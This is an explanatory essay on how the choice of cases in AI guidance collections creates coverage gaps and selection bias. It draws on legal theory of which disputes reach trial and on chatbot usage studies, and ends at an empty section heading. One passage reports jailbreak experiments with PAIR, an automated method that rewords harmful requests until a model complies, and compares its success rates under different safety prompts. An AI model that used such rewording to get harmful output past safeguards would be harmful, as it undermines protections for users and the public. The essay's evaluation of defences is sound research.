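# Coverage Gaps and Selection Bias in Curated Case Collections for AI

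## What is a curated case collection, and what can be wrong with one?

A curated case collection is a set of concrete situations that an AI system might face, each with a recorded judgment on how the system should respond. Developers and researchers use these collections to guide, train or test AI systems, usually alongside written principles. The idea comes from the common law, where judges settle a new dispute partly by comparing it with earlier ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to build law and legal methods into AI systems, lists repositories of prior decisions among the approaches that legal reasoning has already inspired. Nobody can judge every situation in advance, so someone has to choose which ones to include. A poor choice can leave some situations without guidance and give a distorted picture of those the collection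 does include.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Some people would want the assistant to write the plan, while others would want it to bring up the harm of smoking first, or to refuse. OpenAI uses this request as an example in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shows the example with two answers. OpenAI marks the answer that helps with the plan as compliant and the answer that opens with ethical questions as a violation.

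The *case* is the request, described in enough detail for someone to judge it. The *verdict* is OpenAI's ruling on it. The tobacco case becomes a *precedent* if the assistant later receives a request for a casino's business plan and the tobacco verdict serves as a reason to answer in the same way. (Lawyers use the word a little more loosely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) adopts an old dictionary definition under which an earlier case can serve later ones as either an example or a rule.) The *curator* chooses, describes, edits or discards the cases, and need not be the person who gives the verdicts. OpenAI does both jobs for the Model Spec. It has also collected views on model behaviour from over 1,000 people worldwide, whose preferences matched the document in many cases and departed from it in others. So a verdict records what somebody decided,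 which may differ from what most people think.

### What people do with decided cases

One use of a case collection is to look up similar cases when making a decision. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an AI system consult precedents to adapt its answer to an unfamiliar request. The precedents are stored outside the model, so a community can reuse them with other models.

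In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of prompt: one with illustrative cases and a brief instruction to respect social norms and the law, one with a long list of safety rules, and one with no added guidance. They attacked the models with PAIR, an automated method that rewords a harmful request until the model complies. On Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, the attack succeeded 84% of the time without guidance, 56% with the rules and 48% with the cases. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage, the figures were 44%, 78% and 72%. The attack succeeded less often with cases than with rules on both models, but on LLaMA either kind of guidance was a good deal worse than none. The prompt with cases also had far fewer rules in it, so some of its advantage may come from its brevity.

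Cases can also be used in training. The same team fine-tuned models on 500 requests, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. When the reasoning was generated from a prompt with cases, PAIR's success rate against LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell from 44% to 30%; with detailed rules instead, it fell to 38%. On Deepthought-8B, the rates for the two methods were 79% and 80%. Developers can also use cases for testing, by withholding the verdicts and checking how often the model's answers agree with them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of this kind, which measures how well models follow OpenAI's document.

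Finally, cases illustrate written guidance, as the tobacco example does. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports a similar example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which the assistant should assume good intent if a user asks which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Such examples are meant for people as much as for models. OpenAI names humans as the primary audience of the Model Spec, and compares the relation between principles and rulings to that between a written constitution and case law.

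### Why some prefer cases to principles

The main argument is that people can agree on a case while they disagree on the principle. Caputo takes this from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who held that participants in legal reasoning often settle on an outcome, and on a narrow reason for it, without sharing any deeper theory. Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In the tobacco request, a libertarian might want the assistant to write the plan because adults may sell what other adults choose to buy. A doctor might loathe the industry but think that a lecture from a chatbot won't prevent any cancers. A lawyer might notice only that the business is legal. All three could quickly agree that the assistant should write the plan, even if they could argue for years over a general principle on lawful but harmful trades.

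Caputo also argues that decided cases make a model more predictable. A developer who tells a model to be "fair" leaves it to interpret the word from its training data, and nobody can predict exactly how it will do that. Decided cases give the word a more definite meaning. In his example, a series of cases differ only in the user's age, and the verdict changes when the user is a minor. The series shows that age matters and roughly where the line falls, and people may accept that line for different reasons.

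Sunstein himself saw a serious difficulty with reasoning from precedent. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so anyone comparing them needs criteria for which similarities matter, and the precedents do not supply those criteria. The tobacco plan, for example, has something in common with both a plan for a brewery and a campaign to sell cigarettes to teenagers. Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher whom Caputo sets against Sunstein, made the related point that a list of courteous acts will not tell you what courtesy requires in a place with other customs. Sunstein's answer was that abstract principles constrain judges even less, because judges can bend them toward whatever outcome they already prefer.

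Caputo does not think that the case-based method, as it stood when he wrote, had solved the problem. In that version, experts choose which features of a case matter, and their choices reflect their outlook. The alternative is to supply enough cases for a model to work out the relevant features itself, which would take a collection covering nearly every possible situation. Caputo calls this impracticable and recommends a mixture of cases and principles. If such coverage is impracticable, as seems very likely, every real collection is a small selection of possible situations, and a good deal depends on how its curators chose the cases.

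### How selection shapes a collection

Sort the requests that people actually make into kinds. Let p(x) be the share of all requests that belong to kind x. Taken over all kinds, these shares form the *deployment distribution*. Let s(x) be the *selection probability*, the chance that a request of kind x, once it arises, ends up in the collection with a verdict. The fraction of all requests that are both of kind x and decided is p(x) times s(x). Dividing by the same product summed over every kind y gives

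share of x in the collection = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(y)s(y)

Suppose that controversial requests are 2% of use and the curator decides 1 in 100 of them, while routine requests are 98% of use and the curator decides 1 in 10,000. Out of a million requests, 20,000 are controversial, and 200 of those become cases. The other 980,000 yield 98 cases, so about 67% of the 298 cases in the collection are controversial. For a given mix of requests, that percentage depends only on the ratio between the two selection probabilities. If the curator decided ten times as many requests of each kind, the collection would have 2,980 cases, and about 67% would still be controversial. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) stress the general point in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that, apart from ordinary sampling error, the biases they list do not shrink as the data set grows.

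The formula covers only cases that arose naturally, but curators also invent cases. They write them from scratch or have a language model vary existing ones, as Feng and colleagues do in their repository at the University of Washington. Invented cases add to the 298 and can raise or lower the share that is controversial. Adding three variants of every controversial case would raise that share to 89% (800 of 898 cases). Adding 600 routine cases instead would lower it to 22%.

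Survey statisticians have terms for the extreme forms of this. They distinguish the population they want to learn about from the frame, the list from which they draw their sample. Rodemann and colleagues define *under-coverage* as some members of the target population being missing from the frame, and *over-coverage* as the possibility that the sample includes units from outside the target population. They write about samples of human behaviour, but the terms also apply to samples of situations. A curator who works only from public forums has under-coverage, because requests that people make only in private have a selection probability of zero. An invented dilemma that no user will ever bring to an assistant is over-coverage, if the collection is supposed to represent actual use. The controversial requests in the example had a hundred times the chance of selection, but they are neither under-coverage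 nor over-coverage, because they belong to the population and the curator can reach them.

### A gap without bias, and bias without a gap

A *coverage gap* is a range of possible situations for which the collection has no case similar enough to guide a decision. A collection has *selection bias* when its cases differ systematically from the situations it is meant to represent, in a way that distorts what people or models learn from it. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

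If a lottery replaced the curator and drew 300 requests at random, the collection would be unbiased but could still have gaps. On average, 6 of the requests would be controversial, which is the right proportion. But a kind of request that makes up one in every thousand would have a 74% chance of not appearing. If a hundred such kinds exist, they account for a tenth of all use, and the sample would miss about 74 of them. These kinds belong to the *long tail*, the many situations that are individually rare but common together. Not every missing kind leaves a gap, since a neighbouring case may be close enough to help. Drawing more requests also helps, although size did not correct the skewed collection of 2,980. With 3,000 random draws, the chance of missing any given one of these kinds falls to 5%.

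A collection can be biased without having a gap. This would be true of the 298 cases if they included at least one good precedent for every kind of request and every verdict was sound. How much the skew matters would then depend on how the collection is used. An assistant that looks up the single most similar case may be barely affected, because the proportions of the other cases don't influence the lookup. But the skew would badly distort a test score. If a model answers 95% of routine requests and 70% of controversial ones correctly, it would be right about 94% of the time in actual use but score 78% on the collection. A developer who used that score to estimate everyday performance would badly underestimate it.

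A collection can have the right proportion of each kind of case and still contain unrepresentative examples. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long commentary on one version of that document, says the document's biggest general flaw is that its examples often come from a "most convenient world", in which the correct answer is overdetermined. A principle may have an example, and so no obvious gap, but the example may give little help with messier requests under the same principle. The formula still applies if the cases are sorted more finely, because within a single kind, clear-cut requests were more likely to be selected than muddled ones.

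### Biased relative to what?

Selection bias is always relative to a target. The target so far has been actual use, but a curator may have good reason to choose another. AI case collections have at least three possible targets: how often a situation arises, how much harm a wrong answer does, and how hard the judgment is.

A collection that mirrored how people use AI would consist mostly of routine cases. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that the "vast majority" of interactions involve everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis, where there is no fundamental conflict between safety, ethics and helpfulness.

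Weighting cases by severity gives a different target. If a wrong answer to a controversial request does a hundred times the harm of a wrong answer to a routine one, then a collection weighted by expected harm should be about 67% controversial, and the 298 cases that looked skewed are in proportion. Jin and colleagues took a similar approach, building their training data from requests they sorted into twelve hazard categories. Their models lost some helpfulness on safe requests after training, and a version that learned flat refusals lost a significant amount. The one-sided selection may have contributed, but every trained version used the same hazardous requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the selection and how much from the answers paired with those requests.

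The third target is difficulty. A *close case* is one that competent judges could reasonably decide either way, and a curator may think verdicts are most useful there because obvious cases don't need a ruling. OpenAI includes few examples in the Model Spec, often places them near an important decision boundary, and relies on broader evaluation suites to cover more of the long tail. OpenAI's CoVal data set, for which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked alternative answers, goes further and concentrates on contested domains to bring out disagreement. Courts end up with a similar selection unintentionally. On H. L. A. Hart's account, which Caputo follows, people mostly apply a rule within its clear core, while the disputes that reach a judge often lie at its vague edge.

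A *salient case* draws attention because it is vivid, recent, famous or controversial, but it need not be close. Tobacco is a contentious subject, for example, yet OpenAI presents the verdict on the business plan as clear. A close case can also be boring, such as whether to tell a user that his cover letter is weak when he asked only for a spelling check. A curator who looks for hard cases by gathering controversial ones will therefore miss many of the hard ones.

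## How does a situation become a decided case?

A man lets someone stay in his apartment as a favour. The guest now refuses to leave, owes him money and has hit him, and the man wants to know whether he can get the guest out without paying for a lawyer. This is one of the 33 situations from which Feng and colleagues began their repository of cases on legal advice, according to a University of Washington project page. Such a situation has to pass a series of filters to become a decided case. It has to happen, and someone has to notice the problem and report it where a curator can see it. The curator has to choose it over other reports and describe it in a form that other people can judge. Those people have to agree well enough to produce a verdict, and the curator has to keep the result.

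Once a situation has arisen, its selection probability s(x) is the product of its chances of passing each of the six remaining filters, given that it passed the earlier ones. Small differences therefore compound. If a controversial request is 1.5 times as likely as a routine one to pass each filter, it is about 11 times as likely to become a decided case.

The early filters are hard to study because most unreported situations leave no trace. Even a full count of reports can be ambiguous. For example, *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) mapped injury claims by zip code and found far more claims per person in poor areas such as Harlem and the Bronx than in rich ones. The researchers suggest that poor people may be injured more often or may be more likely to hire a lawyer after an injury. The first explanation concerns how often the situation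 arises, p(x), and the second concerns s(x). The number of claims depends on both, so we cannot tell from it which one differs.

### Thirty-three legal questions

Feng and colleagues took many of their starting situations, which they call seed cases, from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems. The rest came from case studies and case law that the team's practising attorney already knew. Reddit users are asking other people for help, so the seeds are a reasonable guess about what someone might ask an AI system, but they probably leave out a good deal. People are unlikely to post there if they don't realise that their problem is a legal one, or if they fear that an employer will recognise the story, but they might still mention it to a chatbot in private.

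The team picked the seeds by hand. They don't report how many posts they passed over, so readers can't calculate a selection probability for the 33 they kept. One seed comes from a person invited onto the board of a local bookstore, who shops at its competitors, has an uncle who owns one of them, and holds a lot of stock in Barnes & Noble. It reads more like an exam question on conflicts of interest than a forum post, and a lawyer choosing from memory may well favour problems like this.

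The team then edited some of the forum posts for anonymity and clarity. Editing can remove what made a post difficult, such as a muddled timeline or a fact mentioned only in passing. For example, the published version of the apartment case doesn't include a city or state, although the rules on removing a guest depend on where the apartment is.

In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, in groups of three or four. Most were lawyers in the US or the UK, and two were American law students. The experts saw the seeds with five types of response: a warning that the request violates the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer without facts, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. Each expert said which types were appropriate, meaning that the expert would have no concerns if the person who asked read such an answer.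 They then discussed which features of the case had influenced them. For a mobile game company that sells user data, these included where the company operates, whether any players are minors and what the advertisers collect. In a poster on the project, Zhang and others count 28 such features, or *dimensions*, from the six workshops.

The workshops narrowed the collection less obviously. The team had derived the five types of response from what OpenAI's models already did, so the experts were choosing among existing behaviors. Offering to draft a letter to the violent guest, for example, would not fit neatly into any of the five. Features that lawyers don't usually think about could also go unmentioned, such as whether the man in the apartment was safe, which a social worker might have asked first.

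The team then used the dimensions to prompt GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write new versions of the seeds. Each prompt contained a seed, one dimension and a number that set how many variations to write and how finely they should differ. For the game company, with advertisers' data collection as the dimension, GPT-4 produced three cases, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Machine-written variations are useful, but they stay close to their seeds. If the team had applied all 28 dimensions to all 33 seeds and asked for three variations each time, they would have had 2,772 new cases but still only 33 underlying situations. The style can also become more formal. The seed begins "I run a popular online mobile game company", while one variation begins "I am the proprietor of a prominent online mobile game company",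 which few people would write when asking for help.

### What agreement removes

In the last stage, crowd workers see a case with five responses, one of each type, and rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit a case, which lets them catch details that make no sense.

Feng and colleagues doubt that every case that gets this far would make a strong precedent. They mention cases on which people take no firm stance, perhaps because they don't care much about the outcome, and ambiguous cases, which lack key details or depend on unstated assumptions. A close case need not have either fault. Two raters could know every relevant fact about the violent guest and still firmly disagree about whether a chatbot should give the man specific legal advice or send him to a lawyer.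 Feng and colleagues set no level of disagreement at which a case must be dropped. They were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgments, and they mention a rating method that records each worker's uncertainty, which would help to keep a record of disagreement among raters.

Still, a collection that gives an assistant a single answer needs some rule for turning ratings into a verdict, and a rule that requires broad agreement will remove most close cases. Suppose a curator asks ten people whether a response is acceptable and keeps the case only if at least eight give the same answer. If 95% of the public would give that answer, the case has a 99% chance of surviving. If the public is evenly divided, the chance is 11%. The collection then presents an evenly divided case that survives as one with broad consensus. Another panel of ten would probably reach no verdict on that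 case, and if it did, it would be as likely to pick the opposite verdict as the same one.

Filtering continues after the curator publishes the collection. Feng and colleagues expect an AI system to receive requests with no closely related precedent, and they want to add those requests as new cases. This would help with situations that never reached Reddit, but someone would have to notice that the closest precedent wasn't close enough, which is easy to miss if the system gives a fluent answer anyway.

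### How later projects changed the filters

The group's later work uses cases to help people write rules. From January to April 2024, members of the team observed 19 workshops that OpenAI organised with nine American experts in clinical mental health. The experts sorted examples of users' questions into categories, then drafted rules for the model and voted on them. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) drew on these observations to build *PolicyPad*, a shared editor in which experts can write a policy while testing how a model responds under it. They tried it with 22 experts in mental health and law, in eight groups. Rules written with PolicyPad differed more from OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution than those written with a baseline tool, including more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert.

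Under this arrangement, the experts have to agree on the rule but largely don't need to agree on each case. A scenario in PolicyPad is useful if it exposes a weakness in the draft, even if the experts disagree about the right response to it. The early filters remain, however, because Feng and colleagues sampled their scenarios from data sets that earlier projects had built. A situation missing from those data sets is also missing from PolicyPad unless an expert thinks to add it.

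Discussion may also change how many cases pass a test of agreement. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) had students write course policies with a system that helped them argue from concrete cases. These students reached greater consensus than others whose system gave no such help. The study measured agreement on policies, so it doesn't show that students would also agree on verdicts. But it suggests that a curator who collects independent ratings and discards cases on which raters disagree may lose some that the same raters could have agreed on after discussion.

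Two other proposals change who controls the filters or how openly they use them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) recommends an "AI Court" that would build up precedents to guide the resolution of new and unsettled controversies. A test of agreement tends to remove requests that raise such controversies, though a court that picked its own cases would have considerable influence through that choice alone. *Policy Maps* gives up on full coverage. Its tool lets a developer survey a model's inputs and outputs, mark out regions such as "violence", and attach if-then rules to them. The developer deliberately chooses what to capture and what to leave out, which at least makes the choice visible, but a region the developer never notices still gets no rule.

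### Why close disputes reach court

None of these projects has a theory that predicts which situations will become decided cases. Law has had one since Priest and Klein asked why some disputes go to trial while most settle, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). The answer matters to anyone who learns the law from decided cases, because a settled dispute usually leaves no public verdict.

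Suppose a plaintiff sues a defendant for a sum J. The plaintiff estimates that she has a probability Pp of winning at trial. The defendant makes his own estimate, Pd, of the same thing, the plaintiff's chance of winning. A trial would cost them Cp and Cd, and settling would cost them Sp and Sd. If both care only about the expected amount of money, the plaintiff will accept no settlement below

PpJ − Cp + Sp

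and the defendant will pay no more than

PdJ + Cd − Sd.

They go to trial if the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum. Write C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs together, and the condition becomes

Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J.

So a trial requires a plaintiff who is more optimistic than the defendant, by enough to outweigh what they would both save by settling.

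Priest and Klein added an explanation of where the two estimates come from. They place every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence claim, the more careless the defendant was, the further right the dispute lies. The legal standard is a point on this line, and the plaintiff wins if the dispute lies at or beyond it. Both parties know the standard, but each sees the facts with some error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for both parties.

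Suppose a customer slips in a shop and claims $100,000. A trial would cost each side $15,000 and a settlement $5,000, so (C − S)/J is (30,000 − 10,000)/100,000, or 0.20. The parties will go to court only if their estimates of the customer's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points.

In the close version of the dispute, the shop put out a warning sign but it fell over. The customer believes the facts lie exactly on the legal standard, which gives her a 50% chance of winning. The shop believes they lie one standard deviation to the left, which gives her a 16% chance. She wants at least $40,000 to settle (50,000 − 15,000 + 5,000) and the shop will pay at most $26,000 (16,000 + 15,000 − 5,000), so they go to trial.

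In the clear version, the staff left a pool of cooking oil on the floor all afternoon. The customer puts the facts three standard deviations to the right of the standard, and the shop puts them two to the right. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but she now puts her chance of winning at 99.9% and the shop puts it at 97.8%. She will accept as little as $89,900 and the shop will pay up to $107,800, so they settle.

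*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) works through the same two differences, 34 points and about 2, with a clear dispute that favours the defendant. The effect comes from the shape of the normal curve. A small disagreement about the facts greatly changes the predicted chance of winning near the standard, but far from it almost any view of the facts leads to the same prediction.

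The model gives a selection probability for every point on the line. With the costs in this example, 32% of balanced disputes would go to trial, compared with about 9% of disputes two standard deviations from the standard and just over 1% of those three away. Even balanced disputes mostly settle, because the plaintiff has to be the more optimistic party for a trial to happen, and often isn't. As both parties get better at reading the facts, the disputes that still reach trial lie closer to the standard, with about as many on one side as on the other. This leads to Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs' share of trial victories approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink, provided both sides have the same amount at stake.

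### What has survived forty years of tests

Priest and Klein supported these claims with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, gave the first formal proof that several of them follow from the model's assumptions: tried disputes are not a random sample, the win rate approaches 50% in the limit, and it moves away from 50% if one side has more to lose. Priest and Klein also claimed that selection always brings the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial, but this is true only under some conditions.

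Other models of litigation differ more sharply. In some of them, one party knows the strength of the case and the other doesn't. For example, a surgeon may know whether he made a mistake, while the patient has to make him a single settlement offer without knowing. Surgeons who made a mistake tend to accept the offer, and the others tend to go to trial. The cases at trial are then mostly weak ones, so patients lose more often than they would if every dispute were tried. Models of this kind can produce any win rate, and Lee and Klerman note that in these models extreme cases go to trial more often than close ones. When both parties have partial information, the original result largely holds. Klerman, Lee and Liu, in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, find that close cases are still more likely to go to trial if the two parties' information is correlated.

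In their review, Klerman and Lee accept the claim that tried disputes differ systematically from settled ones, and call it the article's most lasting conclusion. They find that most other models of litigation do not support the 50% prediction and that the evidence for it is weak. Nearly every study that checks whether plaintiffs win half their trials finds that they don't, although this is a rough test because the prediction concerns a limit that real courts never reach. The most favourable evidence is a 1995 study by Joel Waldfogel, in which plaintiffs won close to 50% of trials where trials were rare, while their win rate varied widely where trials were common.

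Klerman and Lee suggest that perhaps the best test of selection itself is a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who asked experts to review insurers' files on medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Someone who learned about malpractice from trials alone would therefore overestimate the share of claims that involved no error. The result is strong evidence of selection, but it fits the story of the well-informed surgeon at least as well as Priest and Klein's.

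Klerman studied an unusual period in thirteenth-century England when judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. He compared settled with unsettled cases, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in one group and 37% in the other. Klerman and Lee give the higher figure for the unsettled cases, but in an earlier article with Eric Helland, they describe the study as showing that strong cases tended to settle. One of these accounts must be mistaken, but on either one the two groups were very different.

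Win rates now seem to reveal something about the law, although Priest and Klein thought selection was too strong for that. They had assumed that about 99% of disputes settle, because only 1% went to trial, but courts also dispose of many cases on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and say that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere, so selection is much weaker than Priest and Klein supposed. In the only direct test that Klerman and Lee know of, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected recessions to bring weaker employment discrimination suits, and the plaintiffs' win rate did fall in recessions. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, nevertheless considers Klerman and Lee "unduly optimistic" about how much win rates can reveal. A similar problem arises in case collections for AI. If 60%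 of the verdicts in a collection favour refusal, that figure reflects both the judges' norms and the choice of cases, and separating the two takes further evidence.

The type of litigant matters as well. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) looked at more than 200,000 federal civil suits and found that individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than corporate ones and won less often. It attributes this to individuals varying more than corporations in how willing they are to litigate. If so, some disputes reach a judge mainly because of who brought them, and their facts may be neither close nor unusual.

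### The evidence from New York

The findings that fit the theory worst come from New York City, where lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have to file a statement with the court when a claim ends, even if it never became a lawsuit. These statements record what the defendant paid, which is normally secret when a claim settles. Between 2004 and 2013, lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx filed 292,689 of them. Helland and colleagues report that 84% of the claims settled, plaintiffs abandoned 13%, and courts decided only 1.3%.

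If courts received an unusual selection of claims, their awards might differ in size from settlements. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found almost no difference on average. The mean settlement was $89,168, and the mean judgment was $92,534, counting as zero the 71% of decided cases in which the plaintiff got nothing. The distribution of settlements also looked like the distribution of successful plaintiffs' awards once they multiplied those awards by the 29% chance of winning.

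Their simplest explanation is that claims were not selected for trial by value. They built a model in which the plaintiff's chance of winning is fixed and known to both sides, the parties misjudge the damages by some percentage, and costs rise in proportion to their estimates. In this model, the size of the claim doesn't affect whether the parties disagree enough to go to trial, so tried claims are a random sample of all claims.

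The paper also shows that the older models can be stretched to fit the same numbers, and notes that two effects could cancel out. For instance, valuable claims might settle more often while defendants bargained the price down. The paper also leaves out the abandoned claims. Formal tests reject the idea that the two distributions are identical, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000.

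A more important limit for the choice of cases is that the New York statements don't record how strong each claim was. A settlement of $12,000 could come from a strong claim for a sprained wrist or a weak claim for a broken back. The data can therefore show that courts received a fair mix of large and small claims, but not that they received a fair mix of clear and close ones, which is what Priest and Klein's theory is about. The malpractice study did look at the strength of claims, and it found substantial selection. Klerman and Lee, who helped write the New York article, still conclude that nearly all the evidence points to some selection.

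### Filters that pull in opposite directions

Caputo compares precedent in law to training data in AI because both are records of the past that guide later decisions. But the two can form in very different ways. Disagreement brings a dispute to court in Priest and Klein's model, while it excludes a case from a collection that requires agreement.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of evenly balanced and very clear situations. If they reached a judge at the rates in the slip-and-fall example, 32% and just over 1%, about 96% of the decided cases would be balanced. If a curator instead kept only the situations on which at least eight of ten raters agreed, about 10% of the collection would be balanced. Both collections would misrepresent the pool, and a correction suited to one would make the other worse. The difference is smaller in real courts, where many tried cases involve weak claims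 or stubborn litigants. Even so, we can't assume that a case collection will share the biases of case law just because it borrows the method.

The gaps differ too. A court's records may contain little about conduct so plainly wrong that every defendant settles, and a newcomer could misjudge how common such conduct is. Judges usually cope because they know the easy cases from ordinary life. An assistant that relies on a collection filtered for agreement instead has plenty of precedents for requests it would probably have handled well anyway, and few for requests people disagree about.

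A curator can also combine the two filters without intending to. Suppose a curator shares OpenAI's preference for examples near a decision boundary and picks close cases at nine times the rate of clear ones, then applies the eight-of-ten rule, which keeps clear cases at about nine times the rate of close ones. The proportions of close and clear cases would be almost the same as in the original pool, so counting them would reveal no bias. Yet each evenly split case would be in the collection only because its ten raters happened to lean the same way, and an assistant that looked it up would find a confident verdict on a question that had divided the public in half.

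## Which situations do AI case collections over-represent?

We can tell whether a collection has too many cases of some kind only if we know how often that kind comes up in use. AI companies have the best records of this. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several analyses of their users' conversations. They sort the conversations mostly with automated classifiers to protect privacy.

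### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% for help with writing and 24% for information. Two-thirds of the practical guidance was tutoring or general how-to advice. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Work accounted for 27% of messages in June 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work's share kept falling until December. Guidance, writing and information were still the leading topics in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

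People seem to use Claude more for work than for personal matters or coursework. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) classed 42% of February conversations as personal and 12% as coursework, which leaves a little under half for work. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical advice. A curator who sampled a single weekday would miss some of these personal conversations, and would collect a great many tax questions if that day were 14 April.

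None of these figures measures how often a request involves contested values, but two other studies allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations and found that in 6% of them the user asked what to do in their own life. Three-quarters of those were about health, career, relationships or money. Ethics was one of five smaller domains that shared the rest, so fewer than 1.5% of all conversations were mainly about ethics. Values can also conflict in the other domains. For example, a question about moving an elderly father into a care home might count as health, even though the user is torn between duty and exhaustion.

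Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, looked for conflicts of this kind in 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public set of conversations with free chatbots. Only 0.9% of the messages asked for personal advice, and a quarter of those contained a tension between values, or about 2 in every 1,000 messages overall. If a quarter of Anthropic's 6% also contained one, the figure would be 15 in 1,000.

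Both numbers are uncertain. The one-quarter figure is based on about 90 messages, and WildChat's users knew that their chats might be published, which probably discouraged some from asking about their marriages. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that power users are unusually prominent in the data. The estimate also leaves out political questions and dangerous requests. Still, value conflicts in personal advice appear to be a small part of use.

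The usage studies also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18, business accounts, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. People may well delete their most sensitive conversations first. Usage is also skewed by occupation. Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of American jobs. Drivers, cooks and builders are under-represented, so a collection that matched Claude's use perfectly would contain few questions from building sites.

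### Judgments from a forum

Online discussion of AI can differ greatly from how people use it. Zao-Sanders (2025) ranked the uses of generative AI from Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, and put therapy and companionship first. In the ChatGPT logs, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play another 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues think the hand-picked sources were unrepresentative. The two studies counted different things, and deleted conversations may hide some intimate ones, but these factors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

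The best-known moral collections come from a single Reddit forum, r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and commenters say who was at fault. Scruples, published in 2021, took 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgments from it. The Commonsense Norm Bank, another early collection, contains shorter scenarios that a model can be asked to label as good, wrong or acceptable. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) still tested models on Norm Bank scenarios and posts from the forum. New collections also come from the forum, including MoralMoments, which *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) introduced.

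The Moral Dilemma Dataset, from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), contains the 22,451 dilemmas posted between July and December 2024, each with a score for how much the commenters agreed. Including every post from those six months removes the curator's choice among them, but the dataset still lacks dilemmas that nobody posted. Other projects select more heavily. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used posts from the first three months of 2025 and dropped any under 1,000 characters, leaving 2,939. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gathered 3,272 posts from the same three months and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. A model tested on those 1,000 posts would face much harder questions than one tested on the 2,939, although both sets come from the same people and period.

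The forum's posts are about conflicts between people. Among people asking Claude for personal guidance, 27% wanted help with health, 26% with their careers and 12% with relationships. Someone who has found a lump or wants to change jobs has no opponent for commenters to blame, so we should expect few such posts. Posters also typically ask whether something they have already done was wrong, such as refusing to pay for a brother's degree, whereas someone who consults an assistant may still be deciding whether to pay. A verdict on blame doesn't settle what the assistant should say, since the assistant could reasonably help with a decision it wouldn't recommend.

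We know less about who is missing. The forum operates in English, while OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use another language, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Nobody seems to have compared posters' countries or occupations with those of AI users. Research from 2022 found that male and older posters tend to receive harsher judgments, but this concerns how commenters treat posters, not how many of each there are. SUITE, another collection from the forum, is described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its creators acknowledge a risk of demographic, cultural and linguistic bias. They balanced their cases across family, friendship, romance, work and society, which guarantees some variety but doesn't reproduce how often each comes up.

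Curators can avoid forums altogether by using chatbot logs. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) drew everyday ethical questions from 837,989 WildChat conversations to get questions that people really bring to a chatbot. These questions are closer to actual use, but they came from a release that excluded conversations WildChat's publishers had classed as toxic, so hostile users are probably scarce in the sample.

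### Incidents that reached the press

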